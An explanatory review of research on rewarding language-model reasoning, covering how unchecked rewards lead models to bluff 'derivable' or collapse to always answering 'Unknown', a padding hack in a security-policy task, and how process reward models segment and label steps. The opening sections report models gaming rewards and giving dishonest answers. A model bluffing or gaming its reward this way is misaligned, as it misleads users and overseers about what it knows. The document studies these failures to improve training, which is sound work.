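In a deductive task, a model must decide whether a conclusion follows from given premises. A developer could reward only answers that come with a checkable proof, but sometimes one of the possible answers has no such proof. For example, tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it is correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what a model learns when its claims are rewarded without being checked.

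Each of the main problems consists of facts, if-then rules and a goal. Suppose the facts are p1 and p2, and the rules are "if p1 and p2, then p3" and "if p3, then p4". The goal p4 is derivable. If the second rule is instead "if p6, then p4", the goal is underivable, because p6 is not a fact and no rule gives it. A model can answer "derivable" and write a proof, or answer "underivable" and list everything that follows from the facts and rules. A program can check both the proof and the list.

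The reward was 1 for a valid proof, r for "underivable" with a valid list, and 0 for "underivable" with an invalid one. The researchers also gave a reward of b for "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate a program check that can't confirm correctness.

Consider an underivable problem. Claiming that the goal is derivable earns b every time. An honest attempt earns r only if the list is valid. If this happens with probability p, the average reward for trying is p × r, so bluffing pays when

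b > p × r.

The same rewards can therefore favour honesty in one model and bluffing in another. The researchers used b = 0.6 and r = 0.831 in both of these cases:

| Problems | p before training | Average reward for trying | Reward for bluffing | Honest answers on underivable problems after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 94% and 96% (two runs) |
| Proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 20%, 36% and 47% (three runs) |

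Before training, the model was honest on 94% of the underivable three-level problems. The small difference in reward between bluffing and attempting mattered because GRPO uses differences in reward within a group of responses. If k of n responses bluff, the average advantage is (n − k)/n × (b − pr) for a bluff and k/n × (pr − b) for an attempt, where b and pr are the average rewards for a bluff and an attempt. With two bluffs among eight responses to a three-level problem, the average advantage is about +0.04 for each bluff and −0.01 for each attempt. These averages are small, but they have the same sign in every group that contains both kinds of response.

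Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on logic problems, buggy programs and school mathematics. They define collapse as at most 20% honest answers, and no run ended in collapse if trying initially earned more reward than bluffing. Their version of GRPO did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. They calculate that dividing would move the break-even point on the two-level problems to r = b, but they did not train a model that way.

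### Why checking can rescue honesty

Some runs ended mostly honest even though bluffing earned slightly more reward at the start. The model gets better at writing valid lists as it trains, so p rises and trying earns more reward. In four runs on two-level problems, trying initially earned 95% as much reward as bluffing. Honesty fell in all four, to as low as 6% in one, and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Over the same period, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which was enough for trying to earn more than bluffing.

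To confirm that checking made the difference, the researchers repeated these runs but rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the original model's success rate, whether or not the list was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but better lists no longer received more. All four of these runs ended with at most 1% honest answers.

Honesty can also fail to recover under a real check if bluffs replace attempts too quickly, because the model then has few attempts to learn from. One solution is to start with a high reward for honest answers and reduce it once the model has improved. After an initial phase that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the three-level model stayed at least 67% honest under the rewards that had otherwise made it bluff.

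Simply increasing the reward for honest refutations can make models attempt them too often. In the programming version, a model could call a program correct without proof, or call it buggy and give an input on which it fails. When the reward for a typical attempt to find a bug was three times the reward for saying "correct", two models became much better at spotting buggy programs. But they recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%. Training on buggy programs had made them more likely to report bugs in any program.

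Training changed the collapsed models' answers much more than the information in their internal activations, which still distinguished derivable problems from underivable ones. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the two-level model's activations. In the collapsed models, the same classifier gave a random derivable problem a higher score than a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

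Developers can avoid this problem wherever a program can check both answers. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid proofs and valid lists, the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest. Developers don't have that option in program testing, where no proof of correctness is available.

### Models that always answer "unknown"

Answering "I don't know" can also be the safe choice. In the school mathematics version, a correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. A model that is right with probability p therefore averages p − λ(1 − p) when it answers. The original model was right 70.1% of the time, so answering and declining had the same average reward at λ = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. At four times that penalty, both training runs ended with the model declining at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

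Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, saw a similar collapse in training that gave no special reward for abstaining. One of their tasks gives a chain of statements about the prices of restaurant dishes and asks for one price. In half the problems they removed a statement, so the price couldn't be worked out and the correct answer was "Unknown". The three small Qwen models they trained with GRPO all ended up answering "Unknown" to every problem, scoring 100% on the unanswerable ones and 0% on the answerable ones.

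When training began, even the best model solved only 0.7% of the answerable problems, so GRPO rarely had a correct answer to reinforce on them. A model could get the unanswerable problems right just by writing "Unknown". These problems probably supplied most of the useful updates, all of which favoured that answer.

Liu and colleagues call this hacking the supervision, but the verifier made no mistakes. It rejected "Unknown" on every answerable problem, and overall accuracy rose, in one model from 10% to 50%. Again, whether this is reward hacking depends on the intended task, since the models gave more correct answers without learning to determine whether a problem has an answer. In a second task, models had to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. After training to imitate worked solutions and then training with GRPO, one model gave the opposite answer, "Yes", every time.

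The models needed examples of success on the answerable problems, so a stricter verifier would not have helped. Liu and colleagues added a correct worked solution to every group of responses, so that each group had at least one to reinforce. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then reached 99% on both kinds of price problem, but the other two models reached only 66% and 61% overall. Starting with easier problems also worked for two of the three models, but only if the first problems were easy enough. The team also tried many kinds of process reward, but none worked.

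### What an exact verifier leaves untaught

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, asked what a model learns when the verifier is never wrong. In their task, a security policy allows or blocks requests from an AI agent. Suppose the policy blocks an email because it contains passwords and is going to a public address. The model has to name a set of facts that forces this decision whatever the other facts are, and the set can't include any unnecessary facts. The model can't see the policy, but it has 30 turns to try altered requests (probes) or ask whether a set of facts is sufficient (checks). The researchers' software can compute every correct answer.

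The first reward still led to hacking. After 25 training steps, the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 58% to 33%, while the reward had risen slightly. The model had started adding unnecessary facts, which the reward formula encouraged. If the only correct answer has two facts, adding an extra one lowers the reward by 0.25, while leaving out a necessary one lowers it by about 0.58. A model that is unsure about a fact therefore gets a higher expected reward by including it if it has more than about a 30% chance of being necessary. The verifier measured everything correctly, but the weights on those measurements favoured adding extra facts.

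The researchers changed the weights so that an extra fact reduced the reward by 0.60 in the same example. Padding decreased, but accuracy on new requests rose only from 53% before training to 56%. The model had been using about 3.5 probes and 25.5 checks per problem, and it now used no probes and spent all 30 turns on checks. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the change in method to the exact reward, but the reward also deducted a small amount for each probe and nothing for a check, which may be a simpler explanation. In a second run with the same settings, accuracy fell to 6%.

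A simple algorithm solves all of these problems with ten checks. It starts with all ten facts and tries removing them one at a time, leaving a fact out whenever the remaining ones are still sufficient. The trained model used three times as many checks and was right about half the time. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate 2,000 examples of the algorithm, it was right 92% of the time. On three policies it had not seen, 94% of its answers were sufficient, but only 48% were exactly correct. It had learned a fixed series of checks that suited the original policy.

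These experiments are small, with a 4-billion-parameter model and two short runs using the corrected reward, but they separate two problems that a faulty verifier would have mixed together. An exact verifier can check whether the model's final set of facts is right. But the reward depended on that set and a few totals, such as the number of probes, so it gave the model no direct information about which of its 30 questions had helped.

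## What counts as a reasoning step

DeepSeek-AI's first objection to process rewards was that a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. A judge can't score a solution's steps until the text is divided into them, and dividing the same text differently can lead to very different scores.

### One argument, three scores

Take this short argument, where the problem supplies every sentence that doesn't begin with "so":

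*Rex is a dog. All dogs are mammals. So Rex is a mammal. Some mammals can swim. So Rex can swim.*

The last inference is invalid because Rex might not be one of the mammals that can swim. Suppose a judge gives a step a score of 1 if the problem supplies it or if it follows from what came before, and 0 otherwise.

| Division | Step scores | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (the whole argument) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
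| Two steps, each ending in a "so" sentence | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Five steps (one per sentence) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.8 |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a process reward as the sum of the step scores. *GRACE* (2026), which concerns reasoning about a supplied text, uses their average, the fraction of steps that a trained judge labels faithful. In this example, both scores rise as the same argument is split into smaller steps. If every inference were valid, the average would be 1 for all three divisions, but the sum would still grow with the number of steps.

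In *GRACE*, the model labels its own steps ("Step 1:" and so on), so it controls how many there are. In the Rex argument, restating three more premises would raise the average from 4/5 to 7/8 without improving the reasoning.

Larger steps can also hide an error. One faulty solution to the fraction problem went from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to the incorrect 5x = 6x − 7, and then to the correct x = 14. A judge that reads line by line finds the mistake. If the last two lines count as one step, that step goes from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to x = 14. The end does follow from the beginning, so a judge that checks only this will accept the step.

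### Cutting up a chain of thought

*TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers divide chains of thought and finds no consensus on what a step is. It splits them at paragraph breaks, the most common method. Counted this way, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 14 steps for a grade-school problem, 95 for a problem from the MATH collection and 469 for one from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that solutions in two standard benchmarks for these models are far shorter, averaging 7.1 and 13.4 steps.

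Many of these steps are not inferences. Belkhiter and colleagues sorted them into 13 types, which include restating the problem, recalling a definition, exploring an approach, self-talk and verification. A step's type is also open to dispute. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o labelled the same 1,000 steps, their agreement was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When models solved a problem correctly, they could already give the right answer after about a third of the steps, on average.

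A logic puzzle shows the difficulty. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A calls B a knave, B claims that A and C are the same type, and C calls A a knight. A model might write:

*Let me try A as a knight. Then B is a knave, so A and C are different types and C is a knave. But C's statement is true, which is impossible for a knave. Scrap that. A is a knave.*

This is a sound proof by contradiction, but most of its sentences make little sense as separate steps. The first is a guess and the fourth is a retraction, and neither can be valid or invalid. The second follows from the guess but is false in the puzzle, where B is a knight.

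The simplest rules split text at punctuation. *PACR* (2025) starts a new step at every newline and after every period followed by a space, and *PDCR* (2026) describes this kind of rule as the most common. *PACR*'s rule would cut the passage into five steps and separate the second sentence from the guess it depends on. Cutting at paragraph breaks would keep the passage together but would still split a longer attempt.

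Developers can also ask the model to mark its own steps. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) instructs the model to enclose each step in tags, which would let it put a guess and its refutation in the same step. Belkhiter and colleagues consider such prompting unreliable because models have not been trained for it. Teaching the format first requires another training stage. A model that places its own tags can also change its score by moving them.

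Other methods use the model's uncertainty to divide the text. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) cut where the model's confidence in the next word drops, arguing that fixed markers usually miss the real decision points. *PRPO* (2026) cuts at a set number of the most uncertain tokens, and *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) uses only uncertain words that signal a transition, such as "thus" or "however". In the puzzle, these methods would probably cut before "But" and "Scrap", where the model could easily have continued differently. Such cuts are a reasonable way to find where plans and retractions begin, but inferences don't necessarily end at those points.

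Splitting where the model is uncertain also produces false boundaries. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) notes that confidence can be low at digits and single characters, and *RREDCoT* (2026) points out that a model may be uncertain between synonyms that lead to the same continuation. *RREDCoT* therefore first cuts at markers such as newlines, then merges the neighbouring pieces with the least uncertainty until the desired number remains.

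The method used to split a solution into steps doesn't always matter much. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* compared cutting at keywords with cutting at drops in confidence, in training meant to shorten solutions. Accuracy was 64.7% with keywords and 64.9% with confidence, and the average lengths were 3,477 and 3,415 tokens. But this training didn't depend on judging whether each step was correct, the task in which a badly placed cut does the most harm.

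*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits the reasoning at the first newline after a roughly fixed number of tokens instead of looking for natural boundaries. It rewards a piece only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above every earlier level. A wrong guess or a retraction therefore usually gets no reward, which is more sensible than marking it false. However, a lucky guess could raise the model's confidence as much as a proof would.

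Zheng and colleagues say that the field has no principled way to decide where a logical thought begins and ends. They would prefer models that learn where to place these boundaries, or judges that score the text at several scales, and they present both as directions for research.

### How large a step should be

Even a text made up entirely of inferences has no natural step size. The smallest step applies a single rule of logic, such as inferring "Rex is a mammal" from "Rex is a dog" and "all dogs are mammals". A program can check such a step by matching it against the rule's pattern. In the proof assistant Lean, proof commands provide ready-made steps, but people rarely write out their reasoning in such detail.

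They are more likely to write "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal", an example from Grennan's *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?* (1994). Textbooks say this argument has an unstated premise, "All men are mortal". Grennan argues that this general statement instead supports a claim the argument already makes, that if Elvis is a man, then he is mortal.

A judge of reasoning steps needs a rule for which premises it may add. Without added premises, the step about Elvis is invalid, and so are most of the steps that people write. But a judge free to add any premise could make the bad inference about Rex valid by adding "all dogs can swim". The rule therefore has to specify what a reader may take for granted, which depends on the reader and the subject.

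Mathematicians leave out much more than one premise. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about refereeing and observed that mathematicians often leave gaps on purpose. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, distinguished three kinds of gap. An author may know the missing steps and omit them, may never have checked that each step follows, or may have in mind a sequence that isn't a proof at all. All three can look the same, so a judge that sees only the text can't tell an omission from a mistake without filling the gap itself.

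Philosophers have tried to say when a gap is acceptable by comparing ordinary proofs with formal ones, in which every step follows an explicit rule. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, considers three versions of this idea:

- An inference is valid only if someone has written out its formal derivation. Almost every published proof is then full of gaps.
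- An inference is valid if a formal derivation exists. A proof that jumps from the axioms straight to the prime number theorem, a deep result about how common primes are, then has no gap, because a formal proof of the theorem exists.
- An inference is valid if someone can *routinely* turn it into a formal derivation. This is meant to rule out the jump, but formalizing an ordinary proof is almost never routine, so it is unclear what the word requires.

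The third version is close to what Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls the standard view of rigour. He concludes that this view is more robust than its critics suggest, but that it depends on an assumption about how mathematicians judge proofs, which evidence from their practice could contradict. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (2022) argues that, if informal proofs are more than strings of symbols, translating one into a formal derivation is a creative act. *Rigor in Context*, in CMS Notes, suggests that judging rigour may be largely social.

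A judge that rewards a step whenever it follows from the problem would also accept a Miracle Step, a sudden jump to the correct answer, because the answer to a well-posed problem always follows from the problem. To reject such a jump, the judge needs a limit on how far one step may go. Without that limit, checking a step can be as hard as proving a theorem, and in first-order logic no program can determine in every case whether a statement follows.

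A judge may lack the context to understand very small steps. Zheng and colleagues give the example of computer code, where scoring every line breaks up the program's structure, but scoring whole functions loses most of the detail that a process reward was supposed to provide.

### Valid, novel and relevant steps

A developer who has settled where each step begins and ends still needs a standard for which steps to reward. Validity is too weak, because repetitions and tautologies are also valid. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for logic puzzles. Steps are checked against it with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

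One of their example puzzles has three houses in a row, each with one person, one pet and one drink. Alice lives directly to the left of the cat's owner. Bob's house serves tea, and the tea is in house 2. Carol has the fish, the dog's owner drinks coffee, and Bob doesn't. The solver also receives the domain constraints, such as the rule that no two people share a house. A step is

- *valid* if it follows from the clues and the domain constraints and is consistent with them;
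- *tautological* if it follows from the domain constraints alone;
- *novel* if it is valid, is not tautological or equivalent to any one clue, and does not follow from the earlier accepted steps together with the domain constraints;
- *contradictory* if it cannot be true together with the clues, the domain constraints and the earlier accepted steps.

Suppose a model has already deduced that Bob is in house 2. The definitions classify some possible next steps as follows.

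| Next step | Valid? | Novel? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is in house 2. | yes | no, it repeats a step |
| Bob is in house 1, 2 or 3. | yes | no, it is tautological |
| Carol has the fish. | yes | no, it restates a clue |
| Carol doesn't drink coffee. | yes | yes |
| Bob drinks coffee. | no, it is contradictory | no |

A reward for validity would credit the first four steps, while a reward for novelty would credit only the fourth. But a novel step can be irrelevant. If the question is where Carol lives, her drink doesn't matter. Alice must have a neighbour on her right, so she can't be in house 3. Bob is in house 2, so Carol must be in house 3.

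The same step can be decisive if the question is who drinks juice. Bob drinks tea and Carol doesn't drink coffee, so Carol drinks juice. But a solution that first works out that Alice drinks coffee doesn't need the step about Carol. The step's relevance depends on the rest of the proof, which the model may not have written yet. This matters less in Ali and colleagues' house puzzles than in most mathematics, because the puzzles ask for the complete arrangement.

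The definition of novelty also excludes some useful steps. Once a model has written that Bob is in house 2 and that Alice isn't in house 3, those steps and the domain constraints imply that Alice is in house 1. Placing Alice is therefore not novel, even though it settles where everyone lives. Under this definition, a model gets credit for extracting new information from the clues but not for working out what its earlier steps imply.

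A large enough leap, however, does count as a reasoning step. If a model wrote the complete solution as its first step, that step would be valid and novel. Hamami's one-line proof of the prime number theorem presents the same difficulty.

Steps that rely on temporary assumptions can also be misclassified. In the puzzle about knights and knaves, Ali and colleagues call "B is a knave" a valid step under the assumption that A is a knight. But their formal definition doesn't account for assumptions, so the solver would classify the statement as contradictory. To avoid this, the model would have to write "if A is a knight, then B is a knave".

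### Training on novel deductions

For each puzzle, the model first translates the clues into formal statements. It then alternates between explanations in ordinary language and formal deductions, and finally gives its solution. The solver checks only the formal deductions, so the required format settles where each step ends. If the translated clues can all be true together, the reward is

R = r_base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × r_proc,

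where

r_base = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy,

r_proc = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction.

The term "parsed" rewards output that the software can read, "format" rewards the right layout, and "consistency" rewards steps that are compatible with the final solution. If the translated clues contradict each other, the model receives only r_base.

The weights make the answer count more than the steps. If every term lies between 0 and 1, a readable, correctly formatted response earns at most 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.60 with a wrong answer and at least 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 with the right one.

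Ali and colleagues trained four fairly small models using GRPO. The table gives the percentage of 700 house puzzles that each model solved completely. The outcome-only column shows results from the better of two prompt formats.

| Model | Outcome reward only | Full reward without novelty | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
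| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

The full reward also beat outcome rewards for every model on two other benchmarks, by 5 to 11 percentage points on law school admission test questions and by 8 to 16 points on knights-and-knaves puzzles. Results varied little over three runs.

Without the novelty term, three of the four models solved fewer house puzzles than with outcome rewards alone, so adding some information about the steps can be worse than adding none. Whether novelty itself made the difference is less clear, because the novelty term is the only part of the reward that rewards valid steps, and removing it also removes the reward for validity. The paper's comparisons don't include a reward for every valid step, including repetitions, which would have separated the effect of novelty from that of validity.

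The novelty term was associated with more concise reasoning and fewer contradictions. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's correct solutions averaged 22 steps with the full reward and 35 without the novelty term. Its failed solutions had 0.5 contradictions per 100 steps with the full reward and 6.8 without the term.

In the fully trained model's failed attempts, 99% of the steps the solver could read were valid. The model solved 78% of the large puzzles, with an average of 4.9 novel steps, but only 20% of the extra-large ones, with an average of 2.1. Its failures on the hardest puzzles therefore seem to come more from deducing too little than from deducing something false.

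Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the model's own translation of the clues. If the model mistranslates one, the solver checks its deductions against the wrong puzzle. They test whether the translated clues lead to a unique answer, but a mistranslated puzzle can have a unique answer too. The method also needs problems that a model can reliably translate into logic, which excludes most open-ended reasoning.

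### Step rewards that failed

Liu and colleagues tried many ways to reward individual steps in their work on honest deduction. In that work, small models learned to answer "Unknown" to every question about restaurant prices. The team divided the reasoning at sentence ends, newlines and explicit step tags. They scored the steps with a language model as a judge, rules that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, and measures of uncertainty. They also tried several ways of distributing the outcome and process rewards between the reasoning and the answer. None of these designs gave any of the three models a useful learning signal on either the price problems or the team's logic problems.

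The two tasks call for different kinds of steps. For the price problems, the model was prompted to work out the price of one new dish per step and state the dish and its price, which a program can check. For the logic problems, where a step might combine several conditional statements, the model was prompted only to use "atomic" steps, with no definition of the term. Liu and colleagues found that even a plausible reward signal was highly specific to one task, which defeated their aim of a general training method.

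They report no measurements for these attempts, so it is hard to tell whether the division into steps, the scoring or the difficulty of the tasks caused the failures. Their models could solve almost none of the answerable price problems before training, whereas Ali and colleagues' models could solve 17% to 50% of the house puzzles when prompted to write formal steps. The failures therefore don't show that step rewards cannot work for deduction. Ali and colleagues made step rewards work by requiring every step to be a formal statement. Nobody has found an equally precise definition of a step for the guesses, plans and retractions of ordinary reasoning, where DeepSeek-AI located the problem.

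## Judging whether a step is correct

A process reward requires dividing a solution into steps and then judging each one. DeepSeek-AI's second objection was that models may not label steps well enough and that human labeling does not scale. The labels can come from people who read the steps, from a language model that reads them, or from software that completes the solution many times from each step and counts how often the answer is right. These methods define a correct step differently, so they can disagree even when each is applied without error.

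### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues gave raters a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. They defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect, or one that the solver has to undo before reaching the correct solution. They counted every step before the marked one as correct and the rest as incorrect.

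The definition covers both steps that state false information and steps that the solver has to withdraw. In the puzzle about knights and knaves, the guess that A is a knight states nothing false, but it counts as a major mistake because the solver has to withdraw it, even though it is part of a sound proof by contradiction. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) would treat this guess more leniently, because they accept a logical approach that turns out to lead in the wrong direction. But they mark a true step as bad if checking it takes extensive effort.

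Raters also disagreed about particular solutions, even in grade-school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues dropped about 20% of their training labels, partly because some raters agreed too little with the others, and kept labels for 1,560 solutions. To evaluate the finished models, they had two raters read each solution. The lowest average rate of reasoning errors for any model was 3.4%. At least one rater found an error in 6.8% of that model's solutions, but the two raters never both found an error in the same solution.

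Process and outcome training led to similar rates of wrong answers (22.3% and 23.5% without reward models), but the reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, the best model trained directly on final answers made reasoning errors in 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based model. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the rates are 2.1% and 0.5%.

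Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels, known as PRM800K, on harder competition problems, where they gave clearly better results than outcome labels. Grade-school solutions have fewer steps, which may explain why the earlier study found so little difference in final answers. Researchers still train judges on PRM800K.

### Labels from completed solutions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the raters with a calculation. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A language model called the completer continues the solution N times from the end of the step. If a* is the reference answer, the step's rollout label is either

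soft label = (number of completions that end in a*) / N

or

hard label = 1 if at least one completion ends in a*, and 0 otherwise.

With N = 8, the team labelled about 440,000 solutions without human readers. Using the resulting judge to choose among 256 solutions per problem gave one 67-billion-parameter model 47.0% accuracy on the MATH problems, compared with 45.3% using a reward model trained on final answers and 45.4% using a majority vote.

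A rollout label estimates the chance of success from a given step, not whether the step is valid. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) writes this quantity as Q^π, the average final reward when policy π finishes the solution. A stronger policy can therefore change a step's label even though the step's text and validity stay the same.

Two invented cases show that how often a step leads to the right answer can be a poor measure of whether the step is valid. In the fraction problem, suppose a response follows 5x = 2(3x − 7) with the false line 5x = 6x − 7. Most completions carry the error through to x = 7, but one in ten corrects the expansion and reaches the right answer, x = 14.

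The other problem asks for the larger prime factor of 8,051. A response begins, "8,051 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7," which is true. Completions that go on trying primes need 19 more divisions before they reach 83 and find that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Suppose only one completion in twenty gets that far without a slip. (There is a quicker route, since 8,051 = 90² − 7² = 83 × 97, but this completer rarely notices it.)

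| Step | Chance that one completion succeeds | Chance of a hard label of 1 with 8 completions | With 64 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False line in the fraction problem | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| True statement about 8,051 | 5% | 34% | 96% |

With eight completions, the false step is more likely to count as correct than the true one. Sampling more completions doesn't help, because the soft labels settle at 0.10 for the false step and 0.05 for the true one, so the false step still ranks higher. With hard labels, 64 completions are enough for both steps to be labeled correct nearly every time.

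Refinements of the method mostly reduce the computation needed for the same estimate or make it more precise. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, start with six completions per step and use up to 32 where the estimate remains uncertain. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) finds the first error by binary search. If any completion from the middle of the solution succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 50-step solution needs about six checks instead of 50. But if a completion recovers from an error in the first half, the search misses that error.

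Xiong and colleagues also tried labels that compare the chance of success before and after a step. An ordinary hard label is the same for a step that raises the chance from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. A relative label would mark the false line in the fraction problem as wrong if the chance had been 90% before it. But it would still mark the true statement about 8,051 as wrong if the chance there had fallen from 40% to 5%.

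### What rollout labels teach a judge

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that training a process reward model on rollout labels turns it into a value model, which predicts future success. To measure the consequences, they trained 7-billion-parameter judges on labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In the first test, a judge picked the best of eight solutions and was scored on the final answer of the one it picked. In the second, ProcessBench, a judge had to identify the first wrong step of a solution or declare the whole solution correct, and its verdicts were checked against human labels. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores zero.

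| Source of labels | Training samples | Best of eight | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, same solutions as the row above | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The team used both rollouts and the judge model to label the same solutions, so the comparison between those two methods is the cleanest. The human labels cover different solutions, so part of their lead may come from the data. Still, the model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the fewest training samples.

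Picking the best of eight solutions gives almost the opposite ranking, although the differences are small and a majority vote scored 66.2, higher than all four judges. This test gives a judge credit for choosing a right answer even if the reasoning is wrong, so a judge can lose points for correctly marking down flawed reasoning. ProcessBench includes solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, which an outcome reward cannot catch. The judge trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of these solutions on average, compared with 38.2% for the judge trained on human labels.

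Zhang and colleagues also found that four publicly available judges gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses, so these judges were largely checking the answer.

### Labels from models that read the steps

A judge model can check a step without finishing the solution. It can reject 5x = 6x − 7 by multiplying out the bracket, and accept the statement about 8,051 after four divisions. It makes mistakes in reading and reasoning, which differ from the mistakes rollouts make, so Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and a 72-billion-parameter judge model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a judge trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge model's labels.

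The 7-billion-parameter judge that they released, trained on data filtered in this way, scored 73.5. The much larger model that had done the reading scored 61.2 when prompted to judge the same benchmark, so the smaller judge outperformed one of the sources of its training labels. However, the filter probably tends to discard the examples from which a judge could learn the difference between a step that is valid and a step that leads to a correct answer. The two sources are most likely to disagree when completions recover from a false step or fail after a true one, and the filter removes the steps on which they disagree.

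Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the eight completions had to succeed for a step to count as correct. Results were best when one was enough and got worse as the requirement rose. In their data, valid steps that rarely led to success may therefore have been a bigger problem than false steps that the model later recovered from.

How a judge reaches its verdict matters, as well as the labels it learns from. Most process reward models give a score without explanation. Xiong and colleagues trained a judge, StepWiser, to write an analysis of each step before its verdict, using GRPO to reward verdicts that matched the rollout labels. StepWiser scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a classifier trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same labels. ProcessBench measures agreement with human judgments, but both judges learned only from rollouts, so the written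 analysis seems to have made up for some of what the labels lacked.

The training also needed equal numbers of good and bad labels. For a smaller model, 70% of the ordinary hard labels were positive, so a judge could get most of the reward by approving everything. Without balancing, the score of one version of the 7-billion-parameter judge fell from 60.5 to 47.9. Labelling was also slow, as generating the completions for 40,000 problems took about two weeks on eight A100 processors.

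A general reasoning model did better than any of these specialised judges. In January 2025, the month DeepSeek published its objections, Zhang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when only prompted to judge the steps. GPT-4o scored 61.9. So at least one model that reasoned at length could already label steps fairly well in short solutions to problems with known answers.

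### Wrong steps that judges accept

PRMBench tests a judge on individual steps and counts redundant or circular steps as errors, as well as false ones. A redundant step can be valid, so a judge can lose points for accepting a step that contains no false claim.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare both kinds of mistake. The paper applies its own method, PRISM, to the judge that Zhang and colleagues released.

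| Judge | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues' 7B judge | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues trace the judge's leniency to its training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a solution with one wrong step may contain many good ones. In ordinary training, the judge learns to predict each label separately, so approving a plausible step is usually the safe choice.

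PRISM trains on pairs instead. Each pair has the same problem and the same earlier steps, followed by one good and one bad continuation. If the judge gives them scores r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters, so approving both continuations earns nothing.

To get enough bad continuations, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and presented them too early. In a quadratic equation, for example, writing the root before the algebra counts as a bad next step even though the root is right. This increased the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without new human labels. It also trains the judge on roughly how much a single step may skip, which a test of validity alone would not do. However, a skilled solver who skips routine algebra could lose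 credit.

On PRMBench, the overall score rose only from 65.5 to 68.0, because PRISM detected bad steps better but also rejected more good ones. On ProcessBench, the combined score rose slightly on grade-school problems and fell slightly on the three harder sets. Much of PRISM's effect was therefore to change the balance between accepting bad steps and rejecting good ones.

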